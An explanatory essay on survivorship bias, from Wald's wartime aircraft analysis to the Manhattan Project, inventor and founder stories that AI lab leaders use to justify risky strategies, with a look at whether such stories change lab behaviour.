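# Survivorship bias in the stories AI labs use to justify risky strategies

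## What is survivorship bias?

Survivorship bias is the error of drawing conclusions from cases that lasted or succeeded without seeing the ones that failed. It is a form of selection bias, in which someone treats part of a group as if it represented the whole. Price (2026), in *Retrieving the Baby*, a philosophical paper on selection effects in physics, defines survivorship bias as the kind in which survival determines whether a case enters the sample. In tables of fund performance, for example, losing funds close and drop out, which raises the average of those that remain. *Survivorship Bias in Emerging Market Small-Cap Indices* (2026) cites an estimate by Brown, Goetzmann and Ross that this inflates the apparent returns of mutual funds by 1 to 2 percent a year.

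The same error can enter arguments about artificial intelligence. A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta. The people who run these labs often cite history to justify strategies that carry risks for themselves and everyone else. Their examples include the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, startups that grew into giants, and the early bet that AI would keep improving if developers trained larger models on more data. Each was a bold bet, meaning a strategy with a wide range of possible outcomes, chosen in the hope of a very large gain. Each also worked, at least on its own terms. What can be learned from these examples depends on how the bets that nobody tells stories about turned out.

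### Abraham Wald and the missing aircraft

The standard illustration of survivorship bias comes from the Second World War, when the mathematician Abraham Wald worked on military problems with the Statistical Research Group at Columbia University. In *A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors* (1980), a set of eight memoranda written around 1943 and published posthumously, Wald tried to work out how likely a hit was to bring a plane down. This was difficult because analysts could count holes only in the planes that came home.

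His simplest version assumes that enemy fire accounts for every lost plane, and that a plane survives each hit with the same probability q, however many hits it has already taken. Let bⱼ be the share of all planes that take j hits. Only a fraction qʲ of those planes gets back, so the share that returns with j hits is aⱼ = bⱼ × qʲ. Turn that round and bⱼ = aⱼ / qʲ. In other words, the returning planes with j hits stand for a larger group, and dividing by qʲ puts the missing ones back. Add up these restored groups and the total has to equal the share of planes that took any hits at all, which is everything except the unhit share a₀:

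a₁/q + a₂/q² + a₃/q³ + … = 1 − a₀

In one of Wald's examples, 400 planes set out and 380 return: 320 with no hits, 32 with one, 20 with two, 4 with three, 2 with four and 2 with five. Solving Wald's equation gives about 0.85 for q, the probability that a plane survives a hit, so roughly 15 percent of hits are fatal. Nobody could calculate that figure from the returning planes alone, because those planes survived every hit they took.

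Wald then asked where a hit does the most harm. For each part of the plane, he compared the share of hits it should receive, based on its share of the surface area, with its share of the holes in planes that returned. Hits tend to be fatal on parts that have fewer holes than their area would predict. To get a survival rate for each part, he divided its share of the holes by its expected share of hits and multiplied the result by the overall survival rate. His example uses invented data, in which 359 of 400 planes return with 202 hits among them.

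| Part of the plane | Share of surface area | Share of hits on returning planes | Chance that a hit downs the plane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engines | 26.9% | 19.3% | 39% |
| Fuselage | 34.6% | 38.6% | 5% |
| Fuel system | 15.4% | 15.4% | 15% |
| Other parts | 23.1% | 26.7% | 2% |

The fuselage has 78 holes and the engines have 39, but a hit to the engines is about eight times as deadly.

Wald was explicit that this analysis cannot be done from the surviving planes alone. Suppose every hole on the returning planes lies in one area. The enemy may never hit anything else, or every hit elsewhere may be fatal, and the holes fit both explanations. To choose between them, Wald needed to know how many planes had set out and how shots spread over a plane. Analysts could estimate that spread from the dispersion of the guns or test it by firing dummy bullets. Anyone who reasons from successful companies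 similarly needs to know how many companies started and roughly how common the admired trait was among them.

In the popular version of the story, air force officers see bullet holes clustered on the fuselage and want armour there, but Wald tells them to armour the engines, because the planes hit in the engines did not come back. Casselman, in *The Legend of Abraham Wald*, a column for the American Mathematical Society, found very little evidence for this scene. Apart from the memoranda, he found two vague passages in a memoir by W. Allen Wallis, the group's director of research, and neither mentions Wald. Casselman's guide to the memoranda is a 1984 article by Marc Mangel and Francisco Samaniego, who worked through the same 400 planes and the same equation, which is a problem in estimation.

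The legend is not baseless, though. In a postscript Casselman added a later remark by Wallis that the military had been inclined to protect the parts with the most holes. And where Casselman writes that Wald offered nothing on what the military should do, he goes slightly too far, since Wald noted in the last memorandum that his results could serve as guides for placing armour. What the retellings mostly lose is the arithmetic. They keep the insight that the missing planes matter and leave out that Wald could estimate anything about them only because he knew how many had left. (The memoranda are themselves survivors. Wallis came across a box of the group's papers while moving house, and the analyst who read through it kept only Wald's.)

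### Two probabilities that are easy to confuse

People who study success often measure the share of famous successes that were bold, then talk as if they had measured the share of bold ventures that succeeded. A decision-maker wants to know the second figure.

A made-up example shows how far apart the two can be. Suppose 1,000 firms follow a bold strategy and 1,000 follow a cautious one, with these results:

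| Strategy | Started | Became famous | Survived modestly | Closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 1,000 | 50 | 0 | 950 |
| Cautious | 1,000 | 0 | 300 | 700 |

Every famous firm is bold, so a writer who interviews famous founders will hear about boldness every time. Yet a bold firm has only a 5 percent chance of fame, and a cautious firm, with a 30 percent chance of staying in business, is six times as likely to survive. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for turning one conditional probability into the other, connects the two figures:

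P(famous | bold) = P(bold | famous) × P(famous) / P(bold) = 1 × 0.025 / 0.5 = 0.05

The vertical bar means "given that". A list of famous firms supplies only the first term on the right, the 1. The other two terms require a count of every firm that started. Without that count, the list is compatible with almost any odds. If another 9,000 bold firms had tried and closed, the same 50 names would be on the list, but a bold firm's chance of fame would be 0.5 percent instead of 5. The choice of survivors also matters, because bold firms make up all of the famous firms but only 14 percent of the 350 firms still in business.

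Krakovsky (2004) reports an example that Jerker Denrell, a researcher on organisations then at Stanford, gives his students. All successful executives brush their teeth, but nobody thinks this explains their success, because everybody knows that unsuccessful people do it too. Bold people who failed are largely out of sight, so the same comparison is hard to make for boldness. Denrell came to the subject during a seminar on people who had founded several companies. The speaker praised their persistence and their ability to win support from sceptics. It struck Denrell that a person would need the same qualities to fail spectacularly, since a bad idea costs most when its champion refuses to drop it and keeps raising money. Managers and writers observe too few failed organisations, a problem Denrell calls the undersampling of failure. He argues that it makes risk-taking look tied to success even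 if risk only makes results more extreme in both directions.

Selection can hide a relationship as well as create one. Price imagines a clinic that treats only people with a Y chromosome, and two rare diseases that only such people can get. The diseases tend to occur together in the whole population, but the link disappears in the clinic's records because every patient has the chromosome. Books about bold, successful firms have a similar defect. If every firm they describe is bold, boldness cannot explain any difference between the firms, and the reader has no cautious firm to compare them with.

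### Base rates and reference classes

The 5 percent in the example is a base rate, meaning how often an outcome occurs among all comparable cases, including failures. The set of cases judged comparable is the reference class. The example uses invented firms, so the class is given, but with real firms somebody has to choose it, and the choice can change the base rate a lot. Wald faced a small version of this problem when he advised treating planes of radically different types separately. The choice is harder for someone who cites the Manhattan Project in support of a large, urgent AI effort. They could group the project with all weapons programmes, with all urgent state-funded technical efforts, or only with those whose basic science was already in place. Each class has its own base rate, so a speaker who picks the class after seeing the results can get nearly any rate.

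Hindsight also distorts how people label decisions. In Krakovsky's account, Denrell observes that people tend to call a decision visionary if it turned out well and reckless if it turned out badly, even when the behaviour was essentially the same. A class of "visionary bets" labelled this way contains no failures, because the failures were labelled reckless. A reference class is useful only if it is defined by features that people could see before the outcome was known.

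A business story can make an analogy look successful if it ends before the analogy fails. *Can LLMs Help Improve Analogical Reasoning For Strategic Decisions?* (Puranam, Sen and Workiewicz, 2025) suggests that stories about well-chosen analogies may be "simply the visible survivors". Kodak's executives modelled their film and camera business on the way Gillette sold razors and blades, and did well. But they also treated digital images as if they were film, and the company never recovered. Wayne Huizenga, who had co-founded Waste Management and bought up local rubbish haulers, took the same approach to local video rental shops at Blockbuster, which later mistook Netflix's business for a version of its own.

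### Three inferences from past success

There are at least three ways to defend a present risk by pointing to past success, and the missing cases are different in each.

The most familiar conclusion people draw from looking only at survivors is that bold strategies succeed. They reason that great achievements came from people who took great risks, so a lab with great aims should take them too. This reasoning leaves out the bold ventures that closed, especially those that ended before anyone thought them worth writing about. It also leaves out the cautious ventures that did reasonably well but never became famous, and without them there is no comparison for the bold ones.

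Survivorship bias can also affect the argument that warnings about AI deserve little weight because the world came through earlier fears about technology. A list of failed prophecies will tend to leave out fears that came true, which people may now remember as ordinary hazards rather than as predictions. It can also wrongly include dangers that were averted because somebody took the warning seriously, since a fear that prompted effective precautions looks unfounded afterwards. And some disasters would have left nobody to draw up the list, which creates a distortion known as an observation selection effect.

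The third inference is drawn from an organisation's own record of risks that have turned out well so far. The sample is a single history, and the organisation describing it is a survivor. Other organisations may have taken the same risks and disappeared, and this one could easily have had different outcomes. Price points out that the larger group behind a biased sample can include possible cases that never came about, as well as actual ones. He also notes that the selection in survivorship bias is not complete until the non-survivors have been eliminated, which makes it awkward to draw a conclusion from results "so far".

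A clean record can be weak evidence of low risk. An organisation that runs a 5 percent chance of disaster every year, independently from one year to the next, still has about a 60 percent chance of getting through ten years unharmed. At a 1 percent yearly risk, the chance is about 90 percent. Ten years without disaster are therefore only one and a half times as likely at the lower risk as at the higher one. Such a record is some evidence of safety, but most organisations running the higher risk would have it too.

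### Bad evidence for a conclusion that may be true

A biased sample weakens an argument without proving its conclusion false. If a famous firm in the 2,000-firm example is worth ten times as much as a modest survivor, the bold strategy produces 500 units of value (50 × 10) and the cautious one 300. Boldness is then better on average, even though 95 percent of the firms that try it close. The two strategies break even when a famous firm is worth six times as much as a modest survivor. Someone who recommended boldness after reading only about the famous firms would have been right, but for a bad reason. This calculation assumes that a firm's closure harms nobody outside it, which is a large assumption for some kinds of failure.

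A critic who alleges survivorship bias also has to identify the missing cases and estimate roughly how much they would change the answer. Missing cases distort the picture only if the trait being studied affects which cases survive. Casselman remarks that in principle all the lost planes could have run out of fuel. This was extremely unlikely, but if it had happened, and fuel had nothing to do with enemy fire, the holes on the returning planes would have been a fair sample of where shots landed. Even a real distortion can be fairly small. An error of 1 or 2 percent a year in fund returns matters to someone saving for retirement, but it would not turn a fund that earned 10 percent into one that lost money.

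## Which success stories do AI labs tell?

The leaders of frontier labs cite bold bets that paid off, but they rarely argue outright that because an old risk succeeded, theirs will too. They usually bring up the Manhattan Project as a model for gathering talent or a measure of how much is at stake. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, makes the clearest argument from survivors in an essay that uses three inventors to show where progress comes from. The labs justify some of their riskiest decisions mainly by arguing that somebody will build powerful AI anyway, and that somebody worse would otherwise build it first.

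One way to tell these arguments apart is to remove the story and check whether the case for the decision is still convincing. If it is, counting failed projects will not weaken it much, though the case may be wrong for other reasons.

### Altman's email of May 2015

On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran Y Combinator, a firm that funds and advises startups, emailed Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX. Altman wrote that he thought humanity could "almost definitely not" be stopped from developing AI. If AI was coming anyway, he wrote, it seemed good for someone other than Google to build it first. He then asked whether Y Combinator should start "a Manhattan Project for AI", which he thought could attract many of the top 50 or so people. Under his plan, a nonprofit would hold the technology on behalf of the world, the staff would earn startup-style pay if the project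 worked, and the project would support all regulation. Musk replied within two hours that the idea was probably worth a conversation, and OpenAI launched that December.

Altman's email to Musk helped bring about a risky decision, the founding of a new competitor in AI. He uses the Manhattan Project's name to tell Musk what kind of organisation he has in mind. He does not say that the project beat long odds or that its success makes his own more likely, and his reasons for founding a lab don't depend on the comparison. The likeness is also loose. The Manhattan Project was a huge, secret weapons programme under the US Army, while by 24 June Altman was suggesting a start with 7 to 10 people in a spare building in Mountain View.

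Past success still affects the choice of phrase, because people name plans after projects that worked. If Altman had named his proposal to gather the best scientists after a failed programme, Musk would have wanted to know what would be different this time. Because he named it after a famous success, both of them could skip that question.

OpenAI's founders could also recruit without any such story. In December 2015 Musk told Altman that the whole point of the launch announcement was to attract talent, and they exchanged drafts of its opening. Both drafts included warnings that the outcome was uncertain and the pay low, but neither included a historical success story. On launch day, without citing a precedent, Musk told the team that larger organisations had them "outmanned and outgunned" but that they had right on their side and he liked the odds.

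### Comparisons with Oppenheimer

Altman brought up the Manhattan Project again in the summer of 2019, over dinner with Cade Metz of *The New York Times*, days after Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI. In Metz's profile, which the NZ Herald (2023) republished, Altman called the bomb effort a "project on the scale of OpenAI" and said his company aspired to the same level of ambition. He also mentioned that he shares a birthday with J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who directed the laboratory that designed the bomb, and paraphrased Oppenheimer as saying that technology happens because it is possible.

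The comparison conveyed how large Altman thought the undertaking was, but it did not persuade Microsoft, which had already agreed to the deal. The line from Oppenheimer repeats the first argument of the 2015 email, that nobody can stop the technology, and adds a famous physicist's authority. Altman also wondered aloud at the dinner whether he was doing something good or something really bad. The story naturally raises that doubt, because the project succeeded by producing a weapon that could destroy cities.

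Andrew Marantz, who investigated Altman for *The New Yorker* with Ronan Farrow, says in the WNYC Studios radio interview *Sam Altman’s Trust Issues at OpenAI* that Altman constantly compares himself to Oppenheimer. He also says that analogies to the Manhattan Project recur throughout the early case for OpenAI. He interprets them as casting OpenAI as the Americans and either Google or China as the Nazis. Farrow adds that being "the good guys" helped OpenAI recruit researchers whom Google could pay more.

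Marantz and Farrow spoke to more than a hundred people close to Altman, so their impression deserves some weight. But the example Marantz gives on air, the 2015 email, is weaker than his claim. The email does not mention Oppenheimer. Altman asked in it whether a Manhattan Project for AI would be a good idea, but Marantz retells this as Altman announcing that the world needs one.

Journalists often make the Oppenheimer comparison themselves, as Weil did in *The Oppenheimer of Our Age* (2023), a profile of Altman for *New York* magazine. In October 2026 a *Vanity Fair* reporter told Altman that if this was the Manhattan Project, he was Oppenheimer. According to 凤凰网's *美媒批OpenAI首席执行官奥尔特曼* (2026), a Chinese summary of the American coverage, Altman answered that AI was the collective work of outstanding scientists and engineers, then added that he did not want to be falsely modest.

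Peggy Noonan, a columnist at *The Wall Street Journal*, replied that he was no Oppenheimer. The US government started and supervised the bomb project under the pressure of war, she argued, whereas private companies are driving AI development without enough public oversight. She accepts the Manhattan Project as a serious precedent but denies that companies competing for the richest stock market listing belong in the same reference class.

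### Rhodes's history at Anthropic

*The Making of the Atomic Bomb*, Richard Rhodes's 1986 history of the Manhattan Project, has become essential reading for Anthropic employees, according to The Information, a technology news site that visited Rhodes in the summer of 2026. The employee book club ordered 100 copies and had Rhodes speak in late 2025. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, counts the book among his favourites. He says he identifies with Leo Szilard, the physicist who first conceived of the nuclear chain reaction and then campaigned to keep it under human control.

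Szilard is an awkward example for anyone who wants to show that bold action works. In 1939 he persuaded the US government to take up nuclear research because he feared that Germany would get a bomb first. In July 1945 he petitioned President Truman, unsuccessfully, not to use the bomb on Japan without first making the terms of surrender public. A reader who identifies with him could conclude that responsible people should build a dangerous technology before irresponsible people do, which supports founding a lab like Anthropic. The reader could instead conclude that the people who build it lose their say over its use, which is a warning to anyone who founds one.

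Amodei puts the chance of AI going "really, really badly" for civilisation at 25 percent, so he takes the danger seriously and isn't inferring safety from a past success. The book seems to give Anthropic's staff a sense of their own role. The Information attributes much of the company's technical and commercial success to their belief that they are important actors at a historic moment. That belief may well raise morale and make people careful. It can also make a lab's participation look necessary, but that is a separate claim that needs its own evidence.

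Rhodes himself gave the book club a calmer message. He told The Information that every new technology sets off a moral panic and that society gradually places legal and moral controls on it. Preachers in 17th-century Britain, for example, called coal the "devil's excrement". The employees treated his book as a cautionary tale, but he gave them a reason to worry less. An order for 100 copies doesn't show which lesson they took.

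### Zuckerberg's inventors

Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay Zuckerberg signed on 10 August 2026, comes closest to a pure argument from survivors. He writes that major steps forward "rarely originate from established institutions alone". His evidence is the brothers in a bicycle shop who believed people could fly (the Wright brothers), a bookbinder's apprentice who worked out how to generate electricity (Michael Faraday), and a kid in a garage who thought everyone could have a personal computer (apparently Steve Jobs or Steve Wozniak of Apple). He expects the pattern to continue as ordinary people get more powerful tools.

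"Rarely" is a claim about frequency, which three examples cannot establish. Checking it would require listing major advances by a rule that ignores who made them, then counting how many came from outsiders. The individual cases are also less clear-cut than the essay suggests. The Wrights fit the claim, and so does one of their failed rivals, Samuel Langley, who ran the Smithsonian Institution and had money from the War Department. His aircraft fell into the Potomac nine days before the Wrights flew. Faraday fits badly because, although he had little schooling, he made his electrical discoveries at the Royal Institution in London, where he had worked since 1813. The words "institutions alone" allow for his case, but they also make the claim very hard to test.

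The stories about inventors help support several of Zuckerberg's decisions. He wants to distribute highly capable AI to billions of people, and says Meta will resume releasing some open models, which anyone can download and modify. He opposes policies that would slow American releases, "even by a month". He would have labs share unfinished versions with the government rather than hold models back for review, so that it can protect critical systems early.

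Most of Zuckerberg's case does not depend on his examples of inventors, so survivorship bias in those examples would not undermine that part. His main argument is about the balance of power. If one person had a superintelligent lawyer, he writes, that person would win cases unfairly, but if everyone had one, the courts would be fairer than they are now. He applies the same reasoning to cybersecurity and business, and adds that foreign labs could overtake American ones during a delay. A critic could reply that attack may be easier than defence in some fields, so giving everyone the same power would not cancel out the danger.

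Zuckerberg writes that towns which brought in railways, highways, electricity and broadband became centres of research and industry, and he hopes that data centres will do the same for the towns that accept them. This comparison leaves out the railway towns that shrank and the towns that prospered without a railway. His claim that 90 percent of people farmed before the industrial revolution is less prone to survivorship bias because it describes a whole population, although it may hide a great deal of hardship during the shift away from farming.

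Altman has made an even broader appeal to the past. 茄子 (2026), in *奥尔特曼最新访谈*, a Chinese account of an interview he gave in July 2026, reports him as saying that every time in history people traded freedom for safety, they lost out in the long run. He was warning against letting a few people or companies control AI. Because he claims this happened every time, a single counterexample would disprove it, and quarantines and seat-belt laws are obvious candidates.

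The organisational lessons of these stories conflict. Altman's Manhattan Project story favours gathering the best people in one place, while Zuckerberg's workshop and garage stories favour handing out tools widely because unknown people may make something unexpected with them. Both approaches have produced real successes, so neither success settles how anyone should organise AI development.

### Rockets, startups and personal experience

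Other labs and their founders tell similar stories. In talks during the mid-2010s, DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis described the company as an Apollo programme for AI. Like Altman's phrase, this conveyed the idea of a large group of scientists working towards one distant goal.

The first three launches by Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, failed between 2006 and 2008, and Musk has often said that a fourth failure would have ended the company. The fourth rocket reached orbit. Although this story consists mostly of failures, it is still subject to survivorship bias because all of them belong to a company that survived.

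Rockets also come up in OpenAI's early correspondence. In January 2016, someone wrote to Musk to congratulate him on landing a Falcon 9, then warned him that publishing AI research openly could increase the risk to the world. Musk passed the letter on. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research lead, replied that the lab should become less open as it got closer to building AI, and Musk agreed. Nobody in the exchange suggested that success with rockets had any bearing on how open the lab should be.

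Personal experience can leave out failures just as business books do. In September 2017, Musk was negotiating the board of a proposed for-profit version of OpenAI, in which he would at first have unequivocal control. He assured Sutskever that, in his experience, boards of good, smart people are reasonable and there is "basically never" a real battle in which one vote is pivotal, so the details of the voting were almost certainly moot. But in 2000, the board of the company that became PayPal had removed Musk as chief executive. In November 2023, OpenAI's board, which was not the one Musk had designed, fired Altman, who was back within days.

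Altman's advice to founders comes closer to claiming outright that boldness pays. In *How to Be Successful*, a blog post from January 2019, near the end of his time as president of Y Combinator, he wrote that most people overestimate risk and underestimate reward, drawing on his observation of thousands of founders. That is much better evidence than biographies of successful founders, because many of the people he watched must have failed. But he gives no count of the failures, and readers cannot check how bold founders did compared with cautious ones.

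The public usually sees only a small part of such a sample. Metz's profile names three of the companies Altman backed: Airbnb, Reddit and Stripe. Altman says he has invested in about 400. His first startup, Loopt, sold for a modest return.

Altman still holds founders up as models. In 凤凰网's *OpenAI创始人最新万字访谈实录* (2026), a Chinese transcript of an August 2026 podcast, he praises Tobi Lütke, head of the online shopping company Shopify, for adopting AI early and using it himself, and observes that many of Lütke's judgements later proved right. He gives a second reason for other chief executives to do the same, one that does not depend on how things turned out. He says executives who never use the tools themselves do not get a feel for them.

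### What the stories are for

The table sorts the main examples by the job each story does. The last column applies the deletion test.

| Speaker and date | Story | Decision or occasion | What the story does | Does the case depend on it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, May 2015 | Manhattan Project | Founding an AI lab | Model of organisation | No |
| Altman, summer 2019 | Manhattan Project and Oppenheimer | Just after the Microsoft deal | Conveys ambition | No |
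| Amodei and Anthropic staff, by 2026 | Szilard and the atomic bomb | No single decision | Warning, identity and morale | No |
| Zuckerberg, August 2026 | Three inventors | Wide release, open models | Evidence about where progress comes from | Partly |
| Zuckerberg, August 2026 | Railway towns | Building data centres | Evidence that investment pays | Largely |
| Musk, September 2017 | His experience of boards | Control of OpenAI | Evidence that a risk is small | Yes |
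| Altman, January 2019 | Thousands of founders | Advice on taking risks | Evidence that boldness pays | Yes |

The stories that matter most as evidence are about startups, boards and local development. The arguments for the decisions most likely to endanger outsiders, such as founding another lab or releasing a powerful model, mostly don't depend on the stories told alongside them, though the stories may still affect how people feel about those arguments. A researcher who joins "the Manhattan Project for AI" may work harder, or ask fewer questions, than one who joins a new software company, and examining the email's logic would not reveal that effect.

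### "It will happen anyway" and "a worse actor would do it"

Musk gave the second of these arguments under oath in April 2026, when he testified in his lawsuit against OpenAI. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that he traced the company's founding to a conversation in which Google co-founder Larry Page called him a "specieist" for putting human survival above that of AI. Musk said Google then had all the money, computers and talent. He had expressed similar concerns in a private email in February 2016, writing that DeepMind, which Google owned, was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be really bad news.

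Counting failed startups or failed weapons programmes would not answer this argument. It depends on a comparison between two futures, which a little algebra can make clear. Suppose a rival working alone would cause a disaster with probability r. A more careful lab would cause one with probability s, and if it enters the race it has a chance p of getting there first. Entering also makes everyone hurry, which adds d to the risk whoever wins. The lab makes the world safer by entering only if

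p × (r − s) > d

If r is 20 percent, s is 10 percent and p is 50 percent (all invented figures), the careful lab's entry removes 5 percentage points of risk. If the extra hurry caused by its entry adds more than 5 points, the lab has increased the overall risk despite being more careful. Past successes matter to this calculation only as evidence that the lab is likely to win or likely to be safe.

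When AI labs say that AI will happen anyway, they are claiming that someone else would probably build it if they didn't. If nobody else would, the argument for getting there first fails. Comparing AI to the Manhattan Project can lead listeners to assume that others would probably build it, without anyone defending that claim, because the project's founders believed they were racing Nazi Germany.

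Altman has also defended risk without citing a success story. In early October 2026, according to 凤凰网, he said that the world should accept some "bad things", including hacking and fraud, for the sake of AI's benefits and the public's autonomy. Here he is weighing harms against benefits, so his argument depends on how large the harms are, who bears them and whether those people agreed.

### What a search for quotations can show

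The early emails are public largely because Altman and Musk fell out. Musk sued, the emails became evidence, and OpenAI published more of them on its blog to defend itself. KTVU's *Live updates* on the trial reports that an advisory jury sided with OpenAI and that the judge dismissed Musk's claims. Both sides cared about what people had promised about money and control, and neither was collecting historical analogies. Anyone who compares these private messages with another lab's polished speeches may find OpenAI's founders unusually grand or blunt because more of their unguarded writing is available.

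Some details in profiles of Sam Altman fit the charge of survivorship bias, but they only suggest what he admires and don't show him reasoning from a past success to a present decision. Forbes' *The Alchemist of AI* (2026) describes a rod of depleted uranium on his desk, part of his collection of historic innovations. The Common Reader's *The St. Louisan Who Could Rule the World* cites a line from his blog about the incredible experience of moving fast in uncharted waters.

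Other statements point the opposite way. In the July 2026 interview that 茄子 summarised, Altman attributed OpenAI's progress between 2016 and 2018 largely to luck. He said that by rights the company should not have survived 2019 and 2020, and that Google should have won. A critic of survivorship bias might say much the same. According to the transcript on 凤凰网, he admitted in August that he had been wrong in 2023 to expect AI to overturn the software industry quickly. In September, he told Fortune that safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast the company moves (*Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns*, 2026). In 2016, Musk told a journalist through an aide that OpenAI was created because history shows that powerful technology is a double-edged sword.

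Public statements also may not reflect what people at a lab believe. Farrow says that Altman tends to tell different groups possibly conflicting things, so that each feels he shares its concerns. If so, what he tells a recruit or an investor may reflect that person's concerns more than his own views. A lab's leaders may also disagree with one another, and its employees may not believe any of what the leaders say.

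It is more informative to start from a decision and collect the reasons people gave for it at the time, whether or not they mentioned history. The reasons for founding OpenAI included a comparison to the Manhattan Project, the belief that the technology was inevitable, and fear of Google. For the release of ChatGPT, Metz's profile gives a reason that doesn't rely on a famous precedent. Altman argued that sharing the technology gradually is safer than perfecting it in private, because people have time to understand the risks and learn to handle them. OpenAI calls this approach iterative deployment.

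## Do these stories change how labs behave?

A success story may influence people even when the argument doesn't need it. It may also play no part in the decision, as when a board approves a launch for commercial reasons and adds the history to the press release afterwards. Experiments show that success stories can change what people believe, but people who have worked at frontier labs mostly blame other things for the labs' speed and risk-taking.

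### A bet on dropouts and graduates

Lifchits, Anderson and colleagues (2021) describe the experiment in *Success stories cause false beliefs about success*. They recruited 1,650 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and asked them to bet on one of two unnamed startup founders, a college graduate and a college dropout. Participants earned 50 cents for taking part, plus a dollar if their pick had built a "unicorn", a startup valued at more than $1 billion.

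Before betting, one group saw five successful founders who had graduated, another saw five who had dropped out, and a third saw no examples. Both sets of founders came from the same five companies: Facebook, Spotify, Twitter, Uber and WhatsApp. For Spotify, the graduate group saw Martin Lorentzon and the dropout group saw his co-founder, Daniel Ek. The companies' fame therefore could not explain a difference between the two groups.

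The researchers disclosed the selection. They told both groups that not everyone believed the claim and that many unicorns had founders of the other kind. Participants then had to confirm that the researchers had chosen the examples for the founders' education, and that the bet would draw on a representative database that excluded those examples. The main analysis left out anyone who got a check question wrong, leaving 1,317 people.

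| Examples shown | People | Bet on the graduate | At least fairly confident | Gave a causal explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five graduates | 451 | 87% | 85% | 49% |
| None | 460 | 47% | 74% | 66% |
| Five dropouts | 406 | 32% | 78% | 32% |

The choice of examples shifted the bet by 55 percentage points, among people who had just acknowledged that the examples were one-sided.

The researchers offered no reason why education should matter, so participants came up with their own. Some thought finishing a degree takes persistence. Others thought dropouts were more creative, and one imagined "a visionary, who doesn't fit the confines of typical education". Among people who gave a causal explanation, 85 percent of those shown graduates favoured the graduate, against 38 percent of those shown dropouts. Only about 3 percent of those shown dropouts, and fewer in the other two groups, seemed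 to be giving the answer they thought the researchers wanted. People who saw no examples gave explanations most often, and three quarters of them were at least fairly confident. People apparently don't need examples to feel sure, and the examples mostly changed which founder they felt sure about.

Lifchits and colleagues had expected the dropouts to be more persuasive, because Mark Zuckerberg is much better known than his Facebook co-founder Eduardo Saverin. But compared with no examples, the graduates moved the bet 40 points and the dropouts only 15. The weaker examples, those of rebels who dropped out, are closer to the story Zuckerberg tells about bicycle shops and garages.

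They also note that a storyteller chooses the trait as well as the cases. In their illustration, only 6 of 17 successes have a certain trait, and it is more common among the failures. A writer can still present five successes, four of which have it. Someone writing an essay about outsiders who changed the world can choose the trait and the examples in the same way.

The experiment probably understates what happens in a lab in one respect, because five names in a table give much less detail than Rhodes's book or a founder's speech. But it may overstate it in other ways. The researchers set the odds of a bonus at 1 in 500 for either founder, so the bonus was worth a fifth of a cent on average. They also acknowledge that a forced choice between two options may inflate the effect, since a slight change of mind can flip the whole bet. Participants knew almost nothing about the founders, while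 an executive deciding on a launch has test results and a rival's release date to consider. Nobody in the experiment chose between a risky option and a safe one. The 55 points measure a belief about who succeeds, which could affect someone's willingness to take risks but is different from it.

### How a worthless practice can spread

A story that changes one manager's mind can also spread between firms. *In search of excellence* (Strang and Macy, 2001) presents a computer model of "adaptive emulation", in which firms that think they are failing imitate their most successful peers. In the simulations, firms adopt and then abandon practices in waves, even when the practices are worthless.

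A simplified version with invented numbers shows how that can happen. Suppose 100 firms are split evenly among ten practices, none of which has any effect, so profits are pure luck. The most profitable firm happens to use practice A, and the 50 firms with below-average profits all copy it. About 45 of them were using something else, so practice A now has around 55 users. The next year's top firm has about a 55 percent chance of using A, simply because most firms do. If it does, about half of the remaining 45 firms switch to A. If it doesn't, about half of A's users leave, and the fad starts to collapse.

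Each firm copies something the winner really did, but it makes the mistake of judging practice A by the winner alone. On average, firms that use practice A do no better than other firms.

Some evidence suggests that managers behave somewhat like this. *In search of the Èlite* (Strang and Still, 2004) examined managers' accounts of working in benchmarking teams, which study other firms for practices to adopt. The accounts were consistent with the idea that managers innovate in response to problems and draw heavily on success stories. The managers also paid close attention to prestigious firms, a factor the original model left out. Consultants may behave similarly. In a later model by Strang, David and Akhlaghpour, presented in *Coevolution in Management Fashion*, consultants also copy their highest-performing peers, so a fad can arise without consultants knowingly misleading managers.

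The model fits some frontier lab practices better than others. A lab can test whether a larger AI model performs better, so it does not have to rely on another company's reputation. Labs have much more difficulty telling whether secrecy, small teams or fast launches made a company successful, because each company has only one history and luck plays a large part in it. If labs copy worthless habits from one another, these practices are the most likely examples. The model also predicts that labs that have fallen behind will do most of the copying.

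### What insiders blame

Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's Superalignment team with Ilya Sutskever, resigned in May 2024. The team worked on how to control AI systems much more capable than people. Leike wrote that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that he had long disagreed with the leadership about priorities (Goldman and Kahn, 2024). Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, reports that OpenAI had pledged 20 percent of its computing power to the team, but Leike described his researchers as "struggling for compute". Sutskever, who left the same week, wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build AI that was safe and beneficial.

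Calvin French-Owen, an engineer, joined OpenAI in the month Leike left and stayed about a year. In *Reflections on OpenAI*, a blog post of July 2025, he described a strong bias towards action, with people starting projects without waiting for permission. His team built and launched Codex, a coding agent, in seven weeks. He wrote that OpenAI watched Meta, Google and Anthropic closely. He also thought outsiders underrated its safety work, though he saw more effort on practical risks, such as abuse and bioweapons, than on theoretical ones, such as an intelligence explosion. He compared the early company to Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb, to describe it as a group of scientists and tinkerers working at the edge of their field, and did not suggest that the comparison made anyone hurry.

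Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 drew far more attention. He had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then, for four months, at Anthropic. He accused both companies of acting irresponsibly. In his post, as quoted by CTech, he wrote that many people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He wrote that people at Anthropic understand the stakes but are racing to get there first because they believe nobody else will act responsibly.

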